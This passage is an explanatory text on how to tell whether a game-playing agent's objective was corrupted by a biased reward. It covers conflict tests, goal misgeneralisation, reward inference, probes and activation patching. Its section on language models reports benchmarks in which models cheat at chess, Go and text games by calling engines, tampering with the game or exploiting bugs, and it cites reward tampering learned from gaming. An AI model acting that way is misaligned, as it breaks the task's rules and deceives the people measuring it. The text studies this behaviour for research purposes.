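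KataGo's developers later trained it on positions from such attacks. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence along with repeated training against new adversaries and a different network architecture. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with other versions of the circular attack. More training on an accurate reward had evidently not removed the weakness. An experimenter who examined a biased agent more closely than an unbiased one might find this weakness only in the biased agent and wrongly blame the reward.

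Value errors can also be common in an agent that plays perfectly. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) examined AlphaZero in a game small enough to calculate the true value of every legal position. With search, the agent played optimally, but many of its value estimates were badly wrong. In some positions, the policy chose a winning move while the value function predicted a loss. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes the same mismatch and also reports replaying AlphaZero's games without search, drawing moves directly from the policy. The policy alone was not optimal, so search was compensating for errors in both the policy and the value function.

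The number or size of the value errors is therefore weak evidence of a biased reward, but their direction is more informative. If a designer has rewarded captures, the biased network should overrate positions with extra material more than clean networks do. To test this, the experimenter can subtract each position's true value from the network's estimate and measure how the error changes with material. Suppose the error rises by 0.08 per extra pawn in ten biased networks and by 0.01 in ten clean ones, with little variation between seeds. Blind spots like KataGo's would not produce that difference unless they were correlated with material and occurred mainly in the biased networks.

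## Behavioural tests for a corrupted objective

An agent whose value network overrates extra material may still be playing to win but overestimate how much a spare pawn helps, or it may be collecting material for its own sake. These two kinds of agent can have similar match results. They behave differently only when taking a piece clearly loses the game, so a behavioural test has to include positions that offer that choice.

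### What a test has to rule out

Four results together would show that a biased reward has corrupted an agent's objective. First, the agent still plays competently in the test positions. Second, in conflict tests, it consistently makes the move that the proxy favours. Third, it makes that move more often as the bias in its training reward increases. Fourth, a clean control, trained in the same way on the true reward, doesn't consistently make that move.

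Weak agents also lose from winning positions, so the test should control for competence. The experimenter can do this by removing whatever the biased reward favours from each test position and changing nothing else. If an agent wins the altered positions but loses the originals, weakness alone doesn't explain the losses.

The same check helps to rule out poor exploration. An agent that learned early in training that captures are rewarded may never have tried a quiet mating attack, in which case it takes the piece because it hasn't learned that the attack wins. If it plays the attack whenever there is nothing to capture, it has learned that the attack wins.

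An agent that chose between the two moves by coin flip would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of choosing the proxy move in at least 16 of 20 positions, so a preference that consistent is unlikely to be due to chance. This does not show that the biased reward caused the preference, because a tempting capture can also mislead a clean agent. A better baseline is how often clean agents choose the proxy move, and the comparison should use several networks trained on each reward.

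Conflict tests also use positions that are unusual by design. Taking a free queen nearly always wins in ordinary chess, so an agent has seen few positions where it loses, and a network's output in unfamiliar positions can be arbitrary. Arbitrary errors would not all favour the proxy, and they would also appear in equally unusual positions that contain no conflict. Another explanation is harder to detect: the agent may have learned from accurate rewards that captures win, and so captures even where doing so loses. Only comparison with the clean control can reveal this, because the control learned the same rule.

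Testing five levels of bias guards against mistakes in the comparison. A setting that the experimenter overlooked could easily produce a gap between two groups of networks, but it is unlikely to produce a steady rise across all five levels.

### A conflict test in chess

Suppose an experimenter suspects that a chess agent overvalues material. White has a king on g1, a queen on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a queen on h5, a rook on a2 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White is to move and can checkmate by moving the queen to d8, which captures nothing. White can instead take the queen on h5, but then Black checks by moving the rook to a1, White can only block with the queen on d1, and the rook takes it with checkmate.

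If the training reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and *w* for each point of material captured, with a queen worth nine points, the checkmate earns 1 and the capture earns −1 + 9w. The capture pays better once *w* exceeds 2/9, or about 0.22. An agent trained with a bonus of 0.1 should therefore give checkmate almost as reliably as a clean one, while an agent trained with 0.3 should take the queen. Other positions have other thresholds, depending on what White can capture and what the capture costs:

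| Piece White can capture | Capture turns a win into a draw | Capture turns a win into a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Queen (9 points) | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Rook (5 points) | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Knight (3 points) | 0.33 | 0.67 |

These figures assume that White captures nothing else in either line. If an agent's choices change at roughly the points predicted in the table, it is giving the bonus about the same weight as the training reward did.

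The test has to match the suspected proxy. If the reward had counted the lead in material instead of captures, the position above would contain no conflict, because Black wins a queen back before giving checkmate, leaving White with no extra material and a lost game.

An agent that only misjudges how much material helps it to win should instead mate on d8 once its search finds the checkmate, however highly its network rates an extra queen, because the rules settle the value of that line. It will take the queen only where the punishment lies beyond its search. Conflict tests should therefore include positions where the punishment comes quickly enough for the search to find it. If the agent takes the queen only when its search scores finished games by the training reward, the bonus is affecting its choice through the search.

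Two further positions test whether the agent sees the checkmates. The first removes the black queen, and the agent should still find checkmate on d8. In the second, the experimenter plays the capture for White and gives the agent the black pieces. If the agent then gives checkmate on a1, it can see that the capture loses. An agent that passes both tests but still takes the queen in the original position is unlikely to have overlooked either checkmate. It may still have a blind spot in any one position, so the experimenter needs many positions, with different pieces and different mates.

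### A wrong goal from a correct reward

Agents can fail conflict tests even when their training reward was accurate. Langosco, Koch and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation* in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue a different goal from the one it trained on.

Their best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the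 same result, and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also collected them elsewhere.

How often an agent gets the coin is a poor measure of its goal, because the coin may lie in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent, a small difference that could come from the standard agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible to measure how often an agent would touch it by accident. Their agents missed a visible coin less often than an invisible one, even when every training coin had been at the end of the level, so they didn't ignore it entirely.

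In a maze game, the agent trained with cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network from this work that had trained with cheese anywhere in a 5×5 area of that corner. This network went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others, so a handful of conflict tests could give a misleading picture of an agent's goal.

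Another maze agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. The margin of error is about six percentage points. The agent clearly preferred colour over shape, but this counts as a wrong goal only if the designer cared about the shape, because the training reward had never distinguished the two.

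Even an agent that moves at random will reach one object or the other, so such a test also needs a measure of skill. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) plots each agent's preference against the time it takes to reach a goal. In its small mazes, a trained agent takes 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for a random agent.

The closest parallel to material in chess is a game in which the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen. A chess agent trained only on results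 might pursue captures in the same way, since they nearly always helped it to win.

A conflict test can also distinguish between two descriptions of the same proxy. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent passed through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, so it was moving right. But its value function was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin did not significantly change it. The policy and the value function had learned different proxies, neither of them the coin. Testing only the agent's moves or only its value estimates can miss this difference.

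Langosco and colleagues also used a calculation to distinguish a wrong goal from weak play. They compared how probable an agent's path would be under two mixtures, one averaging over agents pursuing each possible goal and the other over policies with no goal. In a small gridworld, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for an agent that walked to where the goal used to be and about 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting position changed. The method requires a list of possible goals and their prior probabilities, and it soon becomes impossible to compute as games get larger.

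The reward was correct throughout training in all these games, so a wrong goal does not prove a wrong reward. Langosco and colleagues point out that the two can be told apart by how the agent scores on its training reward. An agent with a misspecified reward scores well while doing something unintended, whereas a misgeneralising agent scores badly. In the chess example, an agent trained with a bonus of 0.3 per point earns −1 + 2.7 = 1.7 for taking the queen, more than the 1 for checkmate, so if it takes the queen it has learned its biased reward. An agent trained on results alone earns −1 for the same move, so if it takes the queen it has learned a proxy from an accurate reward. If the bonus were 0.1, taking the queen would earn −0.1, and the training reward could not explain the choice either, although the bonus might still have encouraged the agent to learn the wrong goal.

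### Preferences that survive retraining

Most of these experiments tested a single conflict at a time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested hundreds, which allowed them to check whether an agent's choices are consistent with one another. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze. Twelve agents had a single goal, and the other 96 trained on one goal for three million steps, then on a second for another three million. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, using 100 mazes per pair.

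Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, much like an Elo rating. The difference between two scores predicts the agent's choice, using the same formula that related the rewards of two clips to a labeller's choice in the Atari experiments. If A scores 1 more than B and B scores 1 more than C, the agent should prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time, B to C 73 per cent of the time, and A to C 88 per cent of the time. No set of scores could fit an agent that chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three-quarters of the pairs and predicted which object the agent would choose more often in each of the rest. They were right 89.73 per cent of the time. Training had not required the agents to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects, and if they had chosen arbitrarily, about half of these predictions would have been wrong.

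The scores also show where the preferences came from. Shape generally counted for more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem. Features of the first goal remained valuable after training on the second, even when the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more valuable and the new one gained less than it otherwise would have.

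A simplified version of Brown and Young's model reproduces all three effects. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training raises both equally until the goal is worth 4. After training on a blue diamond, blue and diamond are worth 2 each. A red diamond is then worth 2 because of its shape, so further training adds 1 to red and 1 to diamond. This leaves diamond at 3, blue at 2 and red at 1. Red would have reached 2 if the agent had trained only on the red diamond. Given a blue ring and a red ring, the agent would choose the blue one in 73 per cent of the cases where it reaches either, although its latest training rewarded red.

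A designer who gives a chess agent a bonus for captures early on, then removes it and trains on results, might therefore still have an agent that prefers captures. The current reward would be correct, so inspecting the code would not reveal the cause. Control agents need the same training stages as the agents under test, with the bias removed from every stage. It is a conjecture that the preference would persist in chess, because Brown and Young used only mazes, one type of network and one training run per agent. The old goal was also usually absent from the second stage of training, so nothing in that stage discouraged the old preference. In chess, an opponent who punishes bad captures would discourage it.

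### How much conflict training needs

The 2 per cent of randomly placed coins in CoinRun raises the question of how many conflicts between the proxy and the true reward an agent must meet in training to learn the right goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used three gridworld games to study this. They call a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy earns less than the best possible true reward by more than a chosen threshold. If this threshold is zero, the other levels cannot correct the agent, because every policy that is best for the proxy there is also best for the true reward.

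When distinguishing levels are rare, failing them has little effect on an agent's average return in ordinary training. If they make up 1 per cent of training and the return in each level lies between 0 and 1, an agent that fails all of them loses at most 0.01 from its average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy pursuing the proxy can count as nearly optimal when training tolerates a shortfall of that size. A high training score is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned the right goal.

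The first test used *domain randomisation*, which draws levels at random in fixed proportions. In a game where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner, and in a version of keys and chests, agents learned the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 per cent was enough. The right proportion evidently depends on the game, so the 2 per cent from CoinRun isn't a general rule.

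The alternative methods choose levels by the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible return. An agent that runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it isn't, so these methods keep choosing levels where the proxy fails. In the corner game, all of them produced the right goal when 1 per cent of levels distinguished it from the proxy. The best combination could alter levels as well as repeat them, and used a program to calculate the best possible return exactly. It worked in all three games at every proportion tested above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

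Most games have no such program. A practical substitute is the highest return the agent has achieved in a level, which is too low if the agent has never played that level well. With this estimate, the method that altered levels did worse than domain randomisation at keys and chests. Some regret-based agents also learned the wrong goal when distinguishing levels were very rare.

All of this assumes that the reward in the distinguishing levels is correct. If the agent were rewarded for reaching the corner, regret would be highest wherever it missed the corner, and the method would train it to go there more reliably. Experimenters can therefore test an agent that has a wrong goal and an untrusted training history by continuing to train it on many conflict positions with the original reward. If the agent switches to the true goal, the reward was probably adequate and the earlier training lacked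 variety. If it pursues the proxy even more consistently, the reward is the more likely cause.

### Inferring the reward from play

In the experiments so far, the experimenter suspected a particular proxy and built tests for it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead uses the player's moves to infer a reward that would explain them. This requires a model of how the player turns a reward into moves, such as "always plays the best move" or "plays better moves more often".

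The heap game with a bonus for taking two counters illustrates the method and its limits. A smaller bonus is enough to make the agent give up a won game when the heap is larger. With ten counters, for example, an agent facing an opponent who keeps taking two can win only by taking one counter at a time, which lets the opponent collect three bonuses.

| Counters left | Winning move | Agent takes two if the bonus exceeds |
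|---|---|---|
| 4 | take one | 2 |
| 7 | take one | 0.67 |
| 10 | take one | 0.40 |

If an agent takes one counter at four and at seven but two at ten, an observer can conclude that its bonus is between 0.40 and 0.67. An observer who saw it play only on small heaps could conclude only that the bonus is below 2. Even a bonus of 0.5, which does no harm at four counters, makes the agent lose a game it could have won at ten.

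This conclusion depends on the observer already knowing that the reward is the result plus a bonus for taking two. Many other rewards fit the same moves. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which rewards remain possible, even with unlimited data. If the player is perfect and the observer sees every best move in every state, the observer still can't rule out any reward with the same best moves. These include rewards with potential-based shaping, and any others that widen or narrow the gap between good and bad moves without closing it.

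A player that makes mistakes can reveal more about its reward than one that always chooses the best move. Suppose the player chooses better moves more often, and how much more often depends on how much better they are. Then a move it chooses 73 per cent of the time has a smaller advantage over the alternatives than one it chooses 99 per cent of the time. If the observer also knows how error-prone the player is, they can work out the reward in the states the player can reach, except for changes due to potential-based shaping and one other kind of change.

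In games with chance, two different reward functions can give a move the same average reward. Suppose a move leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome averages 1, and so does a reward of 2 for A and 0 for B, so the player values the move equally under both. If the probability of A rises to 90 per cent, the first average stays at 1 and the second rises to 1.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for this reason, a reward inferred in one environment can be almost arbitrarily wrong in another with different transition probabilities. In a board game, the opponent's replies take the place of chance, so a reward inferred from games against one opponent may predict an agent's moves badly against another.

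If two rewards always lead to the same moves, a designer who only cares how the agent plays can use either. The ambiguity is harmful when two rewards agree in every position the observer has seen but disagree elsewhere. A perfect player's games reveal especially little about the positions it avoids, where two such rewards can differ enormously. Skalse and colleagues suggest that data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. Conflict tests deliberately collect such varied data by putting the agent into positions where the remaining candidate rewards predict different moves.

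Weak play is a harder problem for this method. If the program assumes that the player is nearly perfect, it will treat every oversight as a preference, and an agent that often leaves its queen open to capture will appear to be rewarded for losing it. Skalse and colleagues list such wrong assumptions about the player as a limitation of their results. Researchers have to measure the agent's competence separately, as in the chess test, before they can infer a reward from its mistakes.

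### Language models that break the rules

A language model playing a game on a computer can sometimes break the rules instead of playing honestly. Two benchmarks published in 2026 count how often models do this. Both resemble conflict tests, with winning or solving the task as the suspected proxy and honest play as the true goal.

In *CHEATBENCH*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models winning positions in chess and Go, and the chance to get help from an engine or tamper with the game. The prompt described a tournament between models meant to evaluate their playing ability. Attempts to do either counted even if they failed. The last column averages ten categories of task, including mathematics, writing and programming.

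| Model | Cheating at board games | Average over all categories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 70% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated at board games but cheated in every episode of several other categories. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that a model did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted.

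Cheating rates also depend heavily on the instructions. In a separate chess test, the prompt originally said that the aim was to measure the model's ability to beat the best chess algorithms. When Phan and colleagues changed that sentence to refer to "chess ability with other players", cheating fell from 90 to 15 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and from 30 to 0 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1, with 20 games in each condition. Even Fable's smaller drop is unlikely to be due to chance. If the wording had made no difference, all six of its cheating games would have occurred under the original prompt only about 1 per cent of the time.

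A model told to beat an unbeatable engine may reasonably conclude that using another engine is part of the task, and the prompts did not explicitly forbid it. As with the yellow gem and the red line, one has to be sure what the true goal was before calling the behaviour a corrupted objective. The results also depended on the software that connects a model to its tools. Replacing the developer's own version with a general-purpose one raised the board-game rate from 50 to 94 per cent for Muse Spark 1.3 and lowered it from 31 to 14 per cent for Kimi K3, with no change in the models' training.

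*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 21 text games in which a program could detect rule-breaking. Each run consisted of three games in a row. The models broke the rules in 17.2 per cent of runs on average, with averages for individual models ranging from 8.5 to 28.5 per cent. Rates varied more by type of opportunity than by model, from 3.8 per cent for manipulating the opponent's instructions to 34.8 per cent for exploiting a bug in the game.

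Roth and colleagues also varied the instructions and the difficulty of three puzzles. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it in all five models they tested, but did not eliminate it. The remaining cases are more convincing because the model can't have misunderstood what was allowed. Cheating became more common in most models and puzzles as the difficulty rose, so a model may cheat partly because it is too weak to win honestly.

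To measure that strength, Roth and colleagues report how often each model won when it followed the rules. The average was 52.1 per cent. The weakest model won 39.6 per cent of the time but broke the rules in only 9 per cent of runs, so weakness alone doesn't lead to cheating. However, models may be more likely to play honestly in games they find easy, which would inflate the win rates of the models that cheat most. Comparing models on identical games with no opportunity to cheat would avoid this problem.

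Neither benchmark can show what reward produced the behaviour. The models differ in size, training data and developer instructions as well as in their rewards, and none can be compared with an otherwise identical model trained without the suspected bias. High rates of cheating could result from a reward that counted wins however the model obtained them, or from a correct reward in training tasks that never allowed cheating. The second explanation would be goal misgeneralisation, as in CoinRun.

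Controlled training is more informative about the cause. Phan and colleagues cite work in which rewarding language models for simple forms of gaming led them to tamper with their reward in other tasks. For board games, an experimenter could train copies of one model on games where cheating is possible, rewarding a different share of dishonest wins for each copy, from none to all. Every copy would then play new games at several levels of difficulty, with other ways to cheat and an explicit ban on cheating. The training reward would be the most likely cause if cheating rose with the share of dishonest wins rewarded, honest playing strength stayed the same, and the copies never rewarded for cheating obeyed the ban.

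## Looking inside the network for the learned objective

Conflict tests show which move an agent prefers, but not which part of the network produces the preference. Suppose a chess agent trained with a bonus for material takes a queen when it could have given checkmate, and then loses. Its value output may be too high for positions with extra material. Alternatively, its value output may be accurate, but its policy output has learned to favor captures. Or both outputs may depend on one internal feature that represents material to be won, which would be the closest of the three to a represented goal.

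The location matters because a search can correct a bad proposal if the value estimates are right, but inflated values misdirect the search. The outputs alone can't reveal a shared feature in an AlphaZero-type agent, because the policy learns from a search that relies on the value function, and a bias in the values soon appears in the policy too. Swapping whole networks shows which output causes the harm, but finding a shared feature requires examining the network's *activations*, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next.

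### Comparing values with solved positions

The simplest check, described earlier for value errors, tests whether the network's error grows with the suspected proxy. It needs only the value output, without search, and positions that computers have solved completely, such as simple endgames.

For example, a king and two knights can't force checkmate against a lone king, so this endgame is a draw and its true value is 0. Suppose the training reward adds 0.1 to the final result for each point of material lead, and a knight counts as three points, so the same endgame is worth 0.6. A network trained on the unbiased reward should output about 0, while one that has learned the biased reward should output about 0.6.

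The test has to match how the agent receives its bonus. If the program gives the bonus at each capture, as MuZero's training would, the value output predicts only future rewards. It should then be about 0 in this endgame even for a biased agent, and the bias would appear earlier, in positions where a capture is still available.

A solved result can also mislead, because a value function learns from the agent's own games. If the agent wins 70 per cent of its games from a theoretically won position and draws the rest, an output of 0.7 is accurate. Playing each position out many times shows what the agent achieves there.

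McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, asked a related question, namely which human chess concepts best predict AlphaZero's value output. They fitted the formula

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b),

where each *c* is a concept as measured by an old version of Stockfish, such as material or king safety, and each *w* is its weight. Repeating this at checkpoints over a million training steps showed when each concept became important. Material began to predict the value at about 16,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility followed at 32,000 steps or later. With piece counts alone, the weights approached the conventional values of the pieces after about 128,000 steps.

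Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, reached similar conclusions from games between checkpoints before he saw these results. In his view, the version at 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely and lost games because of it, while later versions differed mainly in how well they evaluated king safety.

An agent trained on accurate results can therefore look materialistic only because its training is unfinished. This is another reason to compare a biased agent with clean checkpoints of the same playing strength.

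Human judgement is also a poor baseline. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) compared AlphaZero's understanding of chess with that of four grandmasters and reports that AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material than people do. A biased agent could therefore value material as much as a grandmaster does and still value it more than clean networks do.

### Training a probe

A *probe* is a small model that estimates a feature of the position from a network's activations. To build one, the experimenter calculates the feature for many positions with an ordinary program, runs the same positions through the network and saves the activations of one layer. A regression then finds the weighted sum of activations that best approximates the feature. Finally, the experimenter tests the probe on new positions.

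McGrath and colleagues typically used 100,000 positions from human games to fit each probe and 30,000 to test it. Each layer has 16,384 activations, so they added a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. For numerical features they measured accuracy as

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean).

If the material lead has a standard deviation of two pawns across positions and the probe's errors have a standard deviation of one pawn, r² is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, compared with 0 for always guessing the average.

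A probe's good score is weak evidence without controls. McGrath and colleagues also fitted probes to the raw input, to see what the network's calculations had added, and to random numbers, to check that the method couldn't find a feature where none existed. Other researchers fit probes to an untrained copy of the network.

From 64,000 training steps onwards, a probe applied after the tenth of AlphaZero's 20 layers could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation with an r² above 0.75. Probes detected the opponent's checkmate threats more accurately in later layers. Information about threats and material imbalance, which a probe on the last layer alone would have missed, peaked in an early layer and then declined, perhaps because the network uses it for intermediate calculations and then discards it.

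A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses a feature to choose its moves. A probe can count either player's pieces from the raw input or from an untrained network, so it would find the piece count even in an agent that ignored material. A probe may also be detecting something that occurs alongside the feature. Testing it on new positions doesn't rule this out, because the two usually occur together there as well.

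Probes also find only features the experimenter thought to look for. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* instead searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts that nobody had specified, and checked that another AI agent could learn them. A similar search might reveal a proxy the designer had not suspected.

### Changing an activation

The experimenter can test whether the agent uses a feature by changing it inside the network. One method, *activation patching*, starts with two positions that differ in a single detail. The experimenter runs both through the network and saves the activations from the second, then runs the first again with some of its activations replaced by the saved ones. If the preferred move changes, the replaced activations carried information that affects the choice.

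*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* applied this method to the agent that sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner where the cheese had been during training. Three distances, such as the one from the cheese to the corner, predicted its choice in 82.4 per cent of mazes, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing the cheese. The agent's goal therefore depended partly on the layout of the maze.

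A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations. Eleven of them seemed to track the location of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. The agent's most probable move where the two routes divide changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The 11 per cent reflects other disturbances from the replacement, so the location of the cheese accounts for most of the effect.

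Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze. This didn't work for every location, and moving the cheese worked better, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

The paper describes these channels as goal representations, but the edits don't fully establish that, because an agent that avoided cheese would also need to represent where the cheese was. In another experiment, the researchers subtracted the difference between the activations with and without cheese, which made the agent less likely to go for the cheese. They note that this often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. Adding the difference did not make the agent seek cheese more often, though it might have if the difference controlled the strength of a desire. The channels may therefore hold the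 cheese's location, while later layers determine whether the agent goes there.

The same problem would arise in chess. An edit that makes the network represent an extra black queen should change any competent agent's move. An edit that tests for a preference for material has to change how much the network values the pieces without changing which pieces it represents on the board.

An experimenter can't always edit the board to change one feature of a position without changing another. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its king from check. Moving the queen out of danger would expose the king. Editing the network's activations instead avoids this problem, but it can put the network into a state that no real position produces, and its output may then be meaningless.

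Placebo edits help to test whether a particular feature explains a network's behaviour. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* examined a chess network that plays without search. A probe identified pinned pieces, which can't move without exposing their king to check, much better than the controls did. Changing the activations along the probe's direction also changed the network's value output. But two further controls, including a placebo direction for a broader concept, weakened the conclusion that the pin feature itself explained the network's behaviour.

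### Inspecting a learned reward

If the reward source is a neural network, the designer can inspect it before training an agent. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained reward models directly on the true reward, so mistakes by human labellers could not explain any faults. They used saliency maps, which show how much a small change in each part of the image affects the predicted reward. They then tested the hypotheses they drew from these maps on images they made by hand.

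In one gridworld, an agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block in one of two corners. The reward model received the images before and after each step, but the saliency map showed that it relied almost entirely on the second image. The agent covers the goal when it reaches it, and the model seemed to have learned to output 1 whenever no goal was visible. The handmade images confirmed this. The model predicted a reward of about 1 when the goal was deleted, although the agent had reached nothing, and about 0 when there were goals in both corners and the agent was on one of them.

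Yet agents trained on this faulty reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even in a world with two goals. Covering one goal raised the predicted reward from slightly below 0 to about 0, so covering a goal was still the best action. Michaud and colleagues point out that the reward would fail badly if the world contained an object that removed all the goals, because the agent would head for that object instead.

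In the Atari game Seaquest, the reward model's output depended mainly on the score display. In Breakout it depended on the ball, because the score display there updates one step too late to be useful. Michaud and colleagues then removed the display and trained agents on the same reward models.

| Seaquest | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score visible | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
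| Score removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Removing the display made the predicted reward much noisier, but the performance of the agent trained on it fell proportionally less than that of the agent trained on the true reward. The table has only one figure for each condition, so the improvement in their relative performance may be due to chance. The results don't show that removing the display, the clue the reward model relied on most, ruined the model.

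A saliency map marks every change in the reward as important, including changes that leave the best policy the same. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, therefore convert a reward into a simpler equivalent one before displaying it. In the two-square game from the theory section, the shaped reward was −1 for moving from X to Y and 2 for moving back. Removing the potential changes these to 1 and 0, which clearly shows that the agent earns its point by reaching Y. Jenner and Gleave found that the simplified rewards were often much easier to understand.

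Inspecting the reward model reveals what the agent had an incentive to learn, but the agent may have learned something else, as the coin and cheese experiments showed.

### Does Leela look ahead?

The conflict tests relied on search to find the punishment for a bad capture. If a network can look ahead by itself, the agent isn't limited to simple habits when search is switched off, and may still play towards a biased reward several moves away.

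Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested this on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method. They used its 15-layer policy network without search. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each board square, so an experimenter can patch one square at a time.

The test set contained about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and White checkmates with a rook on h4. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network, then patched activations from the altered board into the original.

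If Leela chose the knight move without considering the rook move, the activations on h4 should not matter much. But in layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by an average of 1.88, enough to lower its probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, the most influential one in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

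They also found a connection that passes information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Cutting this connection, one of about 1.5 million, had an effect of more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. A probe predicted where the third move would land with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for an untrained copy of the network.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves, and found that the seventh was near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. In puzzles with two promising lines, disturbing the squares of one line often made Leela choose the other. The mechanism varied with the type of puzzle, and the connection described above mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. Cruz's probes also found information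 about the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies showed no significant direct effect on Leela's choice.

Sceptics accept most of these measurements but doubt that Leela calculates. It may have memorised patterns that span several moves, and such a pattern would also depend on the square where a piece lands later. One sceptic tested Leela on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with a single winning move. If Leela calculated, longer checkmates should be harder, and its estimated chance of winning should be high when it picks the right move. It chose correctly in slightly over half of the problems, but did better on the longer checkmates. Its average estimated chance of winning was about 40 per cent in the problems it solved and about 30 per cent in the others.

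The defenders reply that composed problems may be so hard that Leela often gets the first move right by luck. Their own puzzles excluded moves that the weaker network could find, and they claim only that Leela looks ahead in some positions. Both sides think Leela relies heavily on stored patterns.

The patching results are good evidence that Leela uses information about future moves, but they don't show that it has a general search procedure. In the composed problems, Leela's estimated chance of winning fell to almost nothing when White was far behind in material, even though White had a forced win and Leela had chosen the winning move. Leela's value output is trained on game results, so it can appear to overrate material even when the reward includes no bonus for material.

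### Right answers that the policy drops

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela sometimes computes the right move in an intermediate layer but discards it by the final output. They read a policy from every layer by skipping the layers after it. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer's policy favoured the correct move but the final output did not. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of these puzzles, and the final output usually favoured a quiet move instead. Patching showed that look-ahead was still working normally.

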